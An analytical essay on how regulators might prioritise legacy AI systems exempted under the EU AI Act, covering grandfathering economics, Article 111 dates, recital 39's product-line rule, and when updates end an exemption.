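# How to prioritise AI systems already in use when new safety requirements arrive

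## Why new safety rules often exempt AI systems already in use

Grandfathering exempts things that already exist from a rule that binds new ones, either temporarily or permanently. It is common in pollution law, zoning, professional licensing and gun control, and legislators now use it for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes its strictest duties on the riskiest uses but exempts many systems that companies released earlier. A regulator applying a new AI safety law therefore has to deal with both new systems that must comply from the start and older ones that may not have to comply for years, or ever.

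A legacy system is an AI system that came onto the market or into service before a new requirement applied. To be exempt, it must have done so before the cut-off date. Some exemptions also have an end date, after which the legacy system must comply. Compliance then usually requires a retrofit, which is a safeguard added to a system already in service.

The work falls on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how firms might sidestep the AI Act, notes that the legal definition of a provider also covers a company that has someone else build the system. The deployer uses the system in its own work, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with software it bought.

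A new fire code for apartment blocks has the same parts. Suppose a city requires sprinklers in every block finished after 1 January 2030. That is the cut-off date, and a block from 1970 is exempt. If the code exempts old blocks only until 2040, that is the end date, and installing the sprinklers is the retrofit. But the city need not exempt old blocks at all. In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, the legal economist Shavell (2007) points out that zoning and building rules exempt old structures from many requirements, but that safety and health rules often apply to old and new buildings alike.

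### Four choices for the lawmaker

A lawmaker can exempt existing things permanently. If a new zoning rule requires buildings to be at least 50 feet from the road, a house already built 30 feet from it can usually stay.

A lawmaker can also exempt existing systems until they change. Many zoning codes exempt existing buildings until the owner spends more than some share of the building's value, often half, on alterations. The AI Act has a similar clause for high-risk systems, meaning those in listed sensitive uses or in the safety parts of regulated products. The law firm Abreu Advogados, in *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, describes systems already on the market as largely outside the Act unless their design changes significantly.

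A third option is to exempt existing systems until a set date. The AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. New systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, while those already on the market had until 2 December, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

A new rule can instead apply to everything at once. In Shavell's examples, homeowners had to give up their septic tanks and pay to join a new sewer, and a sand-pit operator had to put up safety fencing before digging any further.

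Exempting old systems until a set date has different effects from delaying the whole law. Kaplow (2003) illustrates this in *Transition Policy* with a ban on a hazardous product. Exempting existing makers lets them go on producing, while postponing the ban lets newcomers produce too. A delay that gives existing makers the same relief therefore does more damage. Kaplow prefers partial application to delay because the last increments of a rule tend to be worth least. A rule applied immediately at 90% strength loses much less than 10% of its net benefit. For AI, this suggests applying the most valuable duties to legacy systems early and the rest later.

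Legislatures write exemptions but rarely settle what the words mean. Under the US Clean Air Act, an old power plant can undergo "routine maintenance" without losing its exemption, but a "major modification" can end it. The Environmental Protection Agency had to decide which work fell into each category, and Shavell describes continuing litigation over the answer, including a court decision that threw out one of the agency's proposed tests. Similarly, for AI, a regulator interprets and enforces the clause, providers alter the systems, and deployers change how their staff use them. A regulator therefore cannot abolish an exemption it thinks unwise, but it can decide how to read the clause, where to look first, and what to ask of providers who are willing to move early.

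### The case for exemption

The EU's reasons, listed in *Recital 177* of the AI Act (European Commission), are legal certainty, time for operators to adapt, and continuity in the use of AI systems. The US Congress had similar reasons when it exempted existing plants from new pollution controls in 1977. Hsu (2006) recounts that supporters argued that a democratic government does not change the rules in the middle of the game, and that pollution equipment is much cheaper to install during construction.

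The argument that owners relied on the old rules is weaker than it sounds. Kaplow calls it circular because owners can expect an exemption only if governments normally grant one, so their expectations are no guide to whether governments should. Firms also know that laws change all the time. A narrower version of the argument survives. *Allocation and Uncertainty* (Nash, 2009) cites an earlier argument by the law professor Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz that it may be unfair to wipe out an investment that was lawful when the owner made it, at least before the owner has earned a reasonable return. That supports an exemption of some years but not a permanent one, and *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) concludes that fairness does not justify exemptions without significant limits.

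The need to keep services running is also a better argument for a transition period than for a permanent exemption. A hospital that had to switch off its triage software overnight might harm more patients than the software's missing safeguards would. With eighteen months' notice, it could fit the safeguards or find a replacement. Nor can anyone retrofit a system to a standard that does not exist yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the AI Act, cited late technical standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the legal requirements. But late standards affect providers of new systems just as much, so they are a reason to delay the rule for all systems rather than to favour old ones.

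Cost is the better argument, and Shavell gives it its clearest form. A factory installed the smoke scrubber that the law required five years ago. A new scrubber is now available that cleans better and costs less. Anyone building a factory today should obviously install the new one. The existing factory is in a different position, because its owner would have to buy a second scrubber and pay to remove the first, and the public would gain only the difference between the two. Write *h* for the harm from an accident, *p*(old) and *p*(new) for its probability under each safeguard, and *c* for the cost of switching. It is better to leave the old safeguard in place when

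*p*(old) × *h* < *c* + *p*(new) × *h*.

Suppose an accident would cost $500,000, and its probability is 10% with no safeguard, 4% with the old safeguard and 2% with the new one. Either safeguard costs $15,000 to install.

| Starting point | Option | Safeguard cost | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system | No safeguard | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| New system | Old safeguard | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
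| New system | New safeguard | $15,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Legacy system with the old safeguard | Keep it | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Legacy system with the old safeguard | Switch | $15,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |

The law should require the new safeguard for new systems but exempt the legacy system. This follows even though the calculation includes the full monetary cost of any harm.

The result depends on conditions that many AI systems do not meet. It assumes that the existing system already has an older safeguard, which in the example is the old scrubber. A legacy system with no safeguard has an expected harm of $50,000, so a retrofit that brings the total down to $25,000 is clearly worthwhile. Shavell thinks exemption can still be right where no earlier rule existed, but the case for it then depends much more on the cost of the retrofit. Many AI systems date from before any safety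 rule written for AI, so a regulator cannot assume that they have older safeguards. The result also assumes that retrofitting is expensive, since any retrofit under $10,000 in the example pays for itself.

Shavell limits the argument to durable precautions, which keep working once someone has paid for them. The argument gives no reason to exempt anyone from rules about continuing effort, such as how often a firm inspects a tank for leaks. Retraining a model from scratch looks like replacing the scrubber, while having a person review the model's decisions looks more like inspecting the tank. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since Shavell counts staff training and reporting procedures as partly durable. Even a sound exemption can become harder to justify over time. Old power plants cost more to maintain each year while pollution controls improve, so Shavell would put a time limit on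 their exemption or make owners produce evidence for continuing it, but he would let the house stay at 30 feet.

Exemptions are also common for political reasons. Harvey (2016) reports Revesz describing exemption as a way to win the support of existing polluters, or at least weaken their opposition. In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) adds that established firms may even want strict rules for newcomers, since those rules keep competitors out. These political reasons justify an exemption only where the alternative was no law at all.

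### The case against

The simplest objection to exempting old systems is that their victims suffer no less. A missed tumour is as bad for the patient whether the software dates from 2023 or 2027. Shavell's calculation already includes that harm, so the objection does not defeat the argument from cost, but it does defeat the idea that a system's age is itself a reason to leave it alone. It also highlights that the provider keeps the savings while the patient bears the risk, which the calculation obscures.

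A second objection is that expecting an exemption distorts firms' investment decisions. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about the law is in many respects like any other business uncertainty, and that leaving firms to bear it is generally more efficient than government relief. His later paper compares relief to government compensation for flood damage, which leads people to build too much on flood plains. Similarly, manufacturers who expect relief if their product turns out to be dangerous invest too much in making it. As Kaplow acknowledges, this argument assumes that the new rule is a good one, since exemption from a foolish rule does some good.

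Shavell replies that where the law already prescribes the scrubber, a firm cannot choose a worse one in the hope of a future exemption. The disagreement therefore depends on how much freedom firms had before the new rule arrived. Power companies under an existing standard had little, but AI providers chose most of their own safeguards before the AI Act, so Kaplow's argument fits them better than Shavell's on this point. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental cases, also finds that such exemptions remove the incentive to cut pollution before regulation arrives. However, Nash and Revesz note that a firm may hold back from complying early if it fears that a stricter standard will soon make its investment obsolete. A promise to protect early compliers for a few years would address that fear without protecting firms that did nothing.

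Exemptions can also encourage firms to rush to qualify. Costello and Grainger show in a model that when past output determines a firm's future rights, firms overproduce before the rule takes effect, and the result can be much worse than having no regulation. Nash's remedy is to use a cut-off date from before anyone knew there would be one. US regulators did this with halibut and sablefish quotas. Vessel owners qualified only if they had made a legal catch in 1988, 1989 or 1990, years before the scheme began. A federal appeals court agreed that a later date would have drawn money and boats into an already overcrowded fishery. The method is hard on people who fished elsewhere in those three years, and firms learn to expect it. The AI Act instead set its cut-off date for high-risk systems two years after it entered into force. Abreu Advogados note a proposal to move that date from August 2026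 to December 2027, which would exempt every system released in between. A future cut-off date gives AI companies an unwelcome incentive to release systems early, though its effect may be small because competition already pushes them to release quickly.

Finally, an exemption gives owners a reason to keep old equipment, because they lose the exemption when they replace it. Huber (2019) warns that the oldest and dirtiest power plants may stay in use longest as a result. Even so, Nash thinks a time-limited exemption can be better than no exemption where investments are large and the government wants to show that it keeps its commitments. Most of the arguments on both sides are compatible with that view.

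### What is different about AI

A scrubber serves one factory, whereas a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can be built into thousands of products, and a flaw in it reaches the users of all of them. The expected harm in Shavell's inequality grows with the number of users, while the cost of fixing a centrally run model may hardly grow at all. This strengthens the case for retrofitting widely used systems.

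What can be done about a flawed system depends heavily on who still controls the software, and may differ even between systems with the same flaw and release date. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can change it remotely for every customer, but one that has published the model for download cannot recall the copies. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act reflects this difference in its new ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council mention reporting channels for misuse where a provider keeps effective control, for instance through a web interface. They also judge whether a corrective measure is reasonable partly by how the provider released the system, including open-source releases.

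Providers also often update AI systems after release, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that the AI Act's definition of an AI system allows for adaptiveness after deployment. Unlike a house 30 feet from the road, which is the same house ten years later, an exempt AI system may have little in common with the one that qualified. If every update ended the exemption, few exemptions would last long, and some providers would put off useful repairs to keep theirs. But if updates never ended it, a provider could keep building new products under an old system's exemption.

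Regulators and the companies that must retrofit legacy AI systems have limited staff. Even where the law permits action on every legacy system, they have to choose which to bring under the new rules first. The same cut-off date and exemption may cover both a chatbot that recommends films and a model that helps decide who gets a hospital bed.

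## Which systems the EU AI Act exempts, and until when

Article 111 of the AI Act determines which legacy systems a regulator can act on, and therefore which ones it can prioritise. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the article with effect from 27 July 2026. It moved the cut-off date for high-risk systems, so much of what lawyers and journalists wrote about the exemption before then is out of date. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording together. The table lists the current dates, starting with the systems that must comply soonest.

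| Type of system | On the market or in service before (cut-off date) | Must comply by (end date) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | No exemption | Already in force: 2 February 2025 for the original bans, 2 December 2026 for two new ones |
| Generative systems (marking of synthetic content only) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
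| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | 2 August 2030 |
| Components of the EU's large-scale IT systems | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| Annex III high-risk systems in private use | 2 December 2027 | Never, unless the design changes significantly |
| Annex I high-risk systems in private use | 2 August 2028 | Never, unless the design changes significantly |

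Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists product-safety laws and covers AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products when the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

### What each clause covers

The European Commission says in its answers to frequently asked questions that the EU AI Act's bans apply whatever a system's release date. Article 5 bans uses such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The amendment added bans on non-consensual sexual images and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both can apply to general image generators as well as purpose-built "nudifier" apps. If a generator's design makes such images foreseeable,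 its provider needs reasonable safeguards, and the European Parliament and Council mention refusal training and prompt filters. If the Commission is right about release dates, an image generator from 2023 without such safeguards needs them added now.

Article 111(4) gave providers four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking synthetic content. The Commission had proposed six months, until 2 February 2027, according to Abreu Advogados. The extension covered only marking, so even an old chatbot had to tell users from 2 August 2026 that they were talking to a machine. The official guidelines came out on 12 November, which left providers 20 days to study them before the extension ended, according to *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker.

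Paragraph 3 covers general-purpose AI models from before 2 August 2025, and its exemption is the next to end. By 2 August 2027, providers of these models must meet the duties that already apply to newer models, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. Their compliance does not extend to products built on the models, because the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A hiring tool built on a 2024 model can therefore stay exempt after the model's provider has complied.

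Paragraph 1 covers AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems, such as the shared databases for visas and border control. The amendment did not change its dates. As a result, a high-risk component that enters service in October 2027 would miss the cut-off for paragraph 1 but still fall under paragraph 2, because the Annex III duties now start that December. It would apparently have to comply by 2 August 2030, five months before the older components covered by paragraph 1.

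Paragraph 2 covers all other high-risk systems. It exempts their operators from everything in the Regulation except the bans, so even duties outside the high-risk chapter do not apply. Read literally, it frees the provider of a legacy hiring tool from registering it in the EU database and from reporting serious incidents under the Act. A legacy chatbot that screens job applicants, which is high-risk, might not have to tell users that it is a machine, even though a customer-service chatbot must. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, and a court may well read the clause more narrowly.

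For systems intended for public authorities, paragraph 2 sets an end date of 2 August 2030, by which both the provider and the deployer must act. A significant design change ends the exemption sooner. Some published accounts, including *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) and the European Commission's FAQ, give 31 December 2030, which is the date for the large-scale IT systems. An authority that planned around that date would be five months late. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the correct date.

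It is less clear which systems are "intended to be used by public authorities". The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider might market a hiring tool to employers in general and then sell it to a city council. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses unless its provider clearly and consistently excludes them. By the same reasoning, the council's tool should have to comply by 2030.

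It is unclear whether the 2030 date covers contractors' systems. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a network of digital rights groups, treats the date as covering systems used on a public authority's behalf, but Article 111 mentions only use by the authorities themselves. A private firm that screens benefit claims for a ministry could therefore argue that its system is permanently exempt.

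### How the cut-off date moved

Until July 2026, Article 111 set 2 August 2026 as the single cut-off for all high-risk systems. The Commission still gave that date in its draft guidelines of May 2026, although it also reported that the high-risk duties would start later. In June, the law firm Slaughter and May concluded in *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* that systems launched between August 2026 and December 2027 would not be exempt. Their providers would have had extra time but would still have had to comply.

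The final text ruled out that reading by replacing the fixed date with "the date of application of Chapter III", the chapter that contains the high-risk duties. Article 113 gives two such dates, one for each annex, and Legal 500 takes the cut-off to be whichever applies to the system in question. Recital 39 of the amending Regulation (on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) fits that reading better than the alternative, because it refers to systems on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply. The singular "date" could also be read as the earlier one for every system, in which case software for a medical scanner that first went on sale in March 2028 would have to comply in August 2028 instead of being exempt.

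For Annex III systems, the duties and the exemption cut-off were both postponed by 16 months. For Annex I systems, the duties were postponed by one year, from August 2027 to August 2028, and the cut-off by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, so the two dates now coincide. The Commission had proposed a cut-off of December 2027 for Annex I systems. The legislature's later date also exempts systems in medical devices, toys and lifts that reach the market in the eight months after that.

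Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to AI in machinery, because the amendment moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A regulator with an old industrial robot on its list should therefore check the machinery rules before relying on the table.

### One unit exempts the whole product line

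The Act defines "placing on the market" as the first making available of an AI system on the EU market (Springlex, 2024, an online edition of the Act). This definition leaves it unclear whether each copy of a system has its own date. Recital 39 clarifies that if at least one unit of a "type and model" was lawfully on the market or in service before the cut-off date, the provider can keep selling further units of the same type and model without new obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

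Suppose a company makes a tool that ranks job applicants. It sells the first copy to a supermarket chain on 15 November 2027, seventeen days before the Annex III cut-off. In March 2029 it sells the same version to a bank. The bank's copy is exempt, even though the high-risk duties have been in force for 15 months by then. A competitor's equally good tool, first sold on 10 December 2027, is not exempt. The competitor needs a risk management system, logs, data governance and human oversight, and must register the tool in the EU database.

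Suppose the company also sells the tool to a city council in 2029. If the tool counts as intended for public authorities, the company and the council have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If the company significantly redesigns the ranking model before the sale, the redesigned tool must comply straight away and go through a conformity assessment. If the November 2027 version broke one of the Act's bans, the first sale was unlawful and does not create an exemption.

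This goes well beyond usual grandfathering. A zoning exemption lets the owner keep a house 30 feet from the road, whereas Recital 39 is more like letting the builder put up new houses at that distance for as long as the plans stay the same. The number of people exposed to an exempt system can therefore grow after the new rules begin, and a regulator that counts only the copies in service at the cut-off date will underestimate the risk.

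A reasonable argument for the rule is that, without it, two identical copies of a program would face different requirements if one customer signed a contract a week after the other. A hospital group that already used an exempt system in four hospitals might also be unable to add it in a fifth. The legislature could have solved both problems by letting providers sell further units for only a year or two, but recital 39 sets no such limit.

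The rule's legal basis is also weaker than its importance suggests. The words "type and model" appear in the recital but not in Article 111, and a recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create rules. The Commission's guidelines are not binding either, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. For now, regulators should expect providers to rely on recital 39 and should assume that they will usually succeed.

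The recital also does not cover small changes, such as bug fixes, although most software changes are small. Later units are exempt while the design "remains unchanged", but only a "significant change" triggers full compliance.

### What counts as a unit in the cloud

Recital 39 suits goods that leave a factory as individual units. Many AI systems have no such units, because the provider runs the software on its own servers and customers log in. The Act still covers these systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) list remote services and software updates among the ways to supply an AI system.

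If a bank signs up in 2029, its use of the service is exempt as long as the service was available in the EU before the cut-off and its design has not changed. This is true whether each customer's subscription counts as a unit or the whole service counts as a single unit that the provider placed on the market once.

Installed and cloud systems differ more in how they are updated. With installed software, the supermarket can keep its 2027 version while the bank buys a redesigned one, so only the bank's version has to comply. A cloud provider usually moves all its customers to a new version together, so a significant change would end the exemption for all of them at once. This makes cloud exemptions easier to lose, which is good for safety if the provider goes ahead with the change. But the provider could also keep the 2027 version running unchanged for customers who prefer it and, under recital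 39, continue selling it to new ones.

The exemption is harder to apply to customised systems. Suppose the hiring company trains a separate version on each employer's past hiring decisions. All the versions have the same name and interface, but they may reject different people. If "type and model" means the product name, every version takes the date of the first, a reading providers will no doubt prefer. If it means the trained model, each version has its own date, and an employer who signs up in 2029 gets a new system with no exemption. The second reading fits the recital better, since a design that produces different decisions for each customer is hard to describe as unchanged.

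Because one unit is enough, a single pilot customer in November 2027 might also secure the exemption for a product that nobody else uses until 2029. A regulator should therefore ask for the first EU contract, proof of which version that customer received, and a comparison with the version now on sale. Planned Commission guidelines may help, as *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a page on a Portuguese government site, lists updates and modifications to existing systems among their subjects.

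### Whether the order follows risk

The end dates amount to an order of priority. Prohibited practices come first, followed by the marking of synthetic content, general-purpose models, public authorities and the large-scale IT systems. High-risk systems in private use come last, if at all. Some legacy systems have until the end of 2030 to comply, and others have no deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect, which is true for new systems but not for all legacy ones.

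The Act bans the practices that its drafters considered worst and allows no exemption for them. Among the systems it permits, however, lower-risk ones often have to comply sooner than higher-risk ones. For example, a program that makes pictures for advertisements had to mark its output by December 2026, while a bank's credit-scoring system, which the Act places in a higher risk category, may never have to comply.

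Part of the reason is that some duties are easier to meet than others. A company that runs an image generator centrally can add a mark to every picture with one software change. The high-risk duties include standards for training data, which a provider may be unable to meet without rebuilding the system. Kaplow's argument for partial application suggests applying the easier duties early, even when the risk is moderate. That is a reason to give credit-scoring systems more time, or to apply only the easier duties to them, but it does not explain why their exemption should have no end date.

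The split between public and private users follows risk even less closely. If a public and a private hospital use the same high-risk triage software, only the public hospital has to comply, by August 2030, although a wrong decision does the same harm in both. The European Commission's page for Recital 177 gives "public accountability" as the reason for treating public authorities differently. This partly justifies the split, because people cannot choose a different police force or immigration service. Much of the most coercive use of AI is also public, so the 2030 deadline covers many dangerous systems. But job applicants have little more choice when most large employers in an industry use the same screening tool.

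Even public authorities have until 2030 to comply, which is late. A legacy system that helps decide asylum claims can run without meeting the duties for two years and eight months after they apply to new systems. The border databases, which affect people with very little power to complain, have until the end of 2030.

The exemption is probably more dangerous for Annex III systems than for Annex I systems. A legacy medical device needed an outside assessment under medical device law, so it is closer to Shavell's factory with an old scrubber, whereas a legacy hiring tool may have had no outside check. The difference is smaller where the older check did not consider AI. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, gave the example of a doll whose chatbot tells a child to do something harmful. Criticising proposals to leave such products to sectoral law, she told Soares that nobody could hold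 the manufacturer accountable until toy safety law included rules for AI.

A regulator that worked through Article 111 in date order would therefore spend its time on some fairly harmless systems while leaving dangerous ones alone. The dates determine when it can compel compliance, but they are a poor guide to which systems it should examine first.

### The dispute over early release

Critics object mainly that the amendment combines a delay with an exemption. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called Article 111 "a loophole" in an interview with Soares. He warned that companies would have an incentive to release systems before the duties begin, especially riskier systems, which carry the most obligations. Caroli pointed out that a hiring system released before 2 December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory,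 which campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that a large part of the high-risk systems released by then would never have to comply.

EDRi and eight allied organisations make the same complaint and also reject the claim that delay improves legal certainty. They argue that companies must prepare for the rules anyway, and that timely guidance and properly funded authorities would have helped companies more. The EU's data protection bodies objected to exempting existing systems as early as 2021, according to a law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. They were less opposed to the delay. In their 2026 opinion, they conceded that some of the reasons for it might be "at least partially objective", according to a summary on the Romanian data protection authority's website, dataprotection.ro.

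Standards and national authorities were both late, so the legislature concluded that keeping the August 2026 start date would raise costs more than was justified. It rejected the part of the Commission's plan that would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, subject to a final deadline, and set fixed dates instead. The data protection bodies had asked whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty.

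Late standards do not explain why the cut-off had to move along with the duties. If the cut-off had stayed at 2 August 2026, a company that launched a hiring tool in early 2027 would have had until December 2027 to comply with general requirements it had known since 2024. The company could fairly object that it had to design the tool before the standards were ready and might have to rebuild it a few months after launch. An end date in 2029 or 2030 would have resolved that problem, and the legislature was willing to set one for public authorities.

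Avoiding disruption is a reason to let a supermarket keep a hiring tool it already uses. It is a much weaker reason to let the vendor sell the same tool to a bank in 2029, because the bank has no existing service to interrupt and could buy a compliant product instead.

How many companies will rush is less certain, because Lagodinsky and Vranken gave no figures when they made their predictions in April 2026. Their reasoning is sound but incomplete. The exemption is worth most to providers whose systems would need the most work to comply, so the systems rushed out are likely to be worse than average. But an early release keeps its value only while the design stays much the same, so a company that expects to rebuild its product every year gains little from a sale in November 2027. The incentive is strongest for systems that providers can leave largely unchanged for years, such as a credit-scoring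 model that a bank rarely revises.

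## Deciding when an update ends the exemption

Article 111(2) does not define the "significant changes" in design that end a high-risk system's exemption. Recital 177 equates a significant change with a substantial modification, a term the AI Act defines. It also mentions changes of intended purpose alongside changes of design.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. An inspector can apply these provisions in five steps:

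1. Establish when the change reached users. Only changes after the cut-off date count.
2. Check whether the provider had planned the change in advance.
3. Compare the system before and after the change against the high-risk requirements, such as those on data governance, human oversight and accuracy.
4. Compare the system's intended purpose before and after the change.
5. Find out who made the change, because that company becomes the provider of the modified system.

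An unplanned change that makes a real difference at step 3 or step 4 ends the exemption, and the provider must then comply in full, as recital 39 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* requires.

The date the exemption ends can be unclear when a provider tests a new version on live users. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes providers that send randomly chosen users to an updated version. Regulators could treat such a trial as development work or as deployment. Treating it as deployment is safer for a hiring tool, because an applicant whom the trial version rejects loses the job however regulators classify the trial.

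The step on intended purpose has a weaker legal basis than the rest. Article 111(2) and recital 39, which is newer than recital 177, mention only design. A provider could therefore argue that a recruitment tool keeps its exemption when an employer starts using it to decide promotions. The argument is weaker for a system that was not originally high-risk. The Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna gives the example of a document-sorting tool that a company turns into one for assessing job candidates. If the company did this in 2029, the tool would not have been high-risk at the cut-off date, so Article 111(2) probably never exempted it.

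The Commission has apparently not yet published its planned guidelines on substantial modification. When the Commission published its draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) reported in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on compliance duties would follow.

### The missing baseline

The definition of substantial modification assumes that the system has had a conformity assessment. A provider that released a hiring tool in 2025 had no duty under the AI Act to carry one out, so there may be no record of the changes it planned, no finding of compliance that a later change could affect, and no assessed purpose.

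Read literally, the definition then leads to one of two absurd results. If no assessment foresaw any changes, every change is unforeseen, and even a modest one could end the exemption. Or, if the system never complied, no change can affect its compliance, and the provider can rebuild it freely. CERRE describes a similar difficulty with general-purpose chat systems, which also lack an initial assessment to compare changes against.

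A regulator therefore needs a different baseline.

| Possible baseline | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The version in service at the cut-off date | Whether the system now behaves differently | The provider may have overwritten it |
| Manuals, contracts and sales material from before the cut-off date | The intended purpose and any planned updates | The provider may have worded them very broadly |
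| An assessment under another law | Which risks someone examined, and within what limits | It may not have covered risks such as bias |
| A new risk assessment of the old version | How the old version measures up to the AI Act | It is expensive, and the provider knows which answer it needs |

It is usually best to judge behaviour by the cut-off version and purpose by the older documents. An earlier medical-device certificate can help, but only with the risks it covered. The Commission takes the same view of certificates under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

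Broad wording is a problem even for new systems. CERRE points out that providers of new systems can choose strategically how many changes to include in the first conformity assessment, since those changes are then less likely to trigger another assessment. Providers of legacy systems have the same incentive and fewer outside checks. A manual from November 2027 could list every update its author can think of. An inspector should give weight to a specific plan, such as yearly retraining on the same kind of data within stated error limits, but very little to a sentence reserving the right to improve the product.

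Comparing each version only with the one before it would miss gradual change. Suppose the share of women a hiring tool shortlists falls by one percentage point after each yearly retraining. No single update looks important, but after eight years the share has fallen by eight points. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges the extra burden. For legacy systems, comparing every new version with the cut-off version would serve much the same purpose.

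### Applying the test to a hiring tool

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance data, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE says this is probably a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. A legacy tool changed in this way should also lose its exemption, because the video feature changes the design whichever baseline the regulator uses.

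CERRE also describes four milder changes and leaves open whether they are substantial. In one, the retailer uses the unchanged tool for every job it advertises. CERRE would presume a substantial modification when a system moves from one use listed in Annex III to another, but it considers expansion within one listed use ambiguous. A legacy tool probably keeps its exemption if the vendor sold it for recruitment in general, because neither the design nor the stated purpose has changed. The exemption is less secure if the manual limited the tool to entry-level retail jobs. The risk may rise in both cases, since a model that identifies good shelf-stackers may be bad at identifying good accountants.

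Routine retraining is harder to judge from documents alone. The HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The same procedure produces a different model each time, which may perform differently across demographic groups. Under Article 43(4), changes to new systems that keep learning after release are not substantial if the provider set them out in advance in the conformity assessment. The provider of a legacy tool could point to a similar plan in an old manual, but the inspector should still test the retrained model. Suppose the old model shortlisted 30% of qualified men and 29% of qualified women, and the new one shortlists 33% and 24%. The inspector should treat that as a significant change even if the manual provided for retraining.

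The retailer might instead use the vendor's settings to adjust the scoring weights and lower the score needed for the shortlist, leaving the code and training data unchanged. Changes within the range the vendor offered before the cut-off date look planned, so the system should normally keep its exemption. Lowering the shortlist score may even help applicants, because more of them reach a human reviewer. New weights can do more harm, for instance if a heavy penalty for career breaks pushes mothers down the list. If the vendor's settings allow almost any outcome, the system should not keep its exemption after every change just because the settings existed before the cut-off date.

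In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model that the tool runs on with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. A regulator should presume that this ends the exemption, because the part that produces the ranking is new. The vendor could rebut the presumption with tests showing that the rankings have barely changed. Some vendors will have to make this change because the companies that run general-purpose models retire old versions. Hiring tools built on such models may therefore lose their exemption within a few years.

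The retailer, not the vendor, makes the first three of these changes. If one of them is substantial, the retailer becomes the provider of the modified tool and takes on the provider's duties. The vendor's other customers should keep their exemption, because nobody has changed their copies. But CERRE finds that the AI Act does not directly require the retailer to tell the vendor about the change, so the vendor could in good faith assure an inspector that the tool is unchanged after one customer has modified its copy.

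### When a change to one system affects another

A system can also start to behave differently when nobody has changed it. CERRE describes a hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. Before surgery, one system estimates each patient's risk of death or major complications. An anaesthesia system uses that score when suggesting doses, and a ward system uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm if the patient deteriorates. A bed-management system then uses the ward system's output when allocating beds and planning discharges.

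The vendor of the risk-scoring system recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared the update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system has looser alarm thresholds for low-risk patients, to spare staff from false alarms, and its vendor validated it with the old scores. If the update moves a patient from the high-risk to the low-risk group, the ward system will raise the alarm later than before. Nobody has tested whether that delay is harmless or could be fatal.

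If the ward system is a legacy system, the regulator probably cannot use Article 111(2) to end its exemption, because its design has not changed. Treating every change in a system's inputs as a change in its design would go too far, because another company's update could then end the ward system's exemption. It would be better for the hospital to run the anaesthesia and ward systems on past patients' data with the new scores before accepting the update. The risk-scoring system's vendor cannot easily do this, because it may not know which other systems the hospital has connected.

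### How other product laws treat changes

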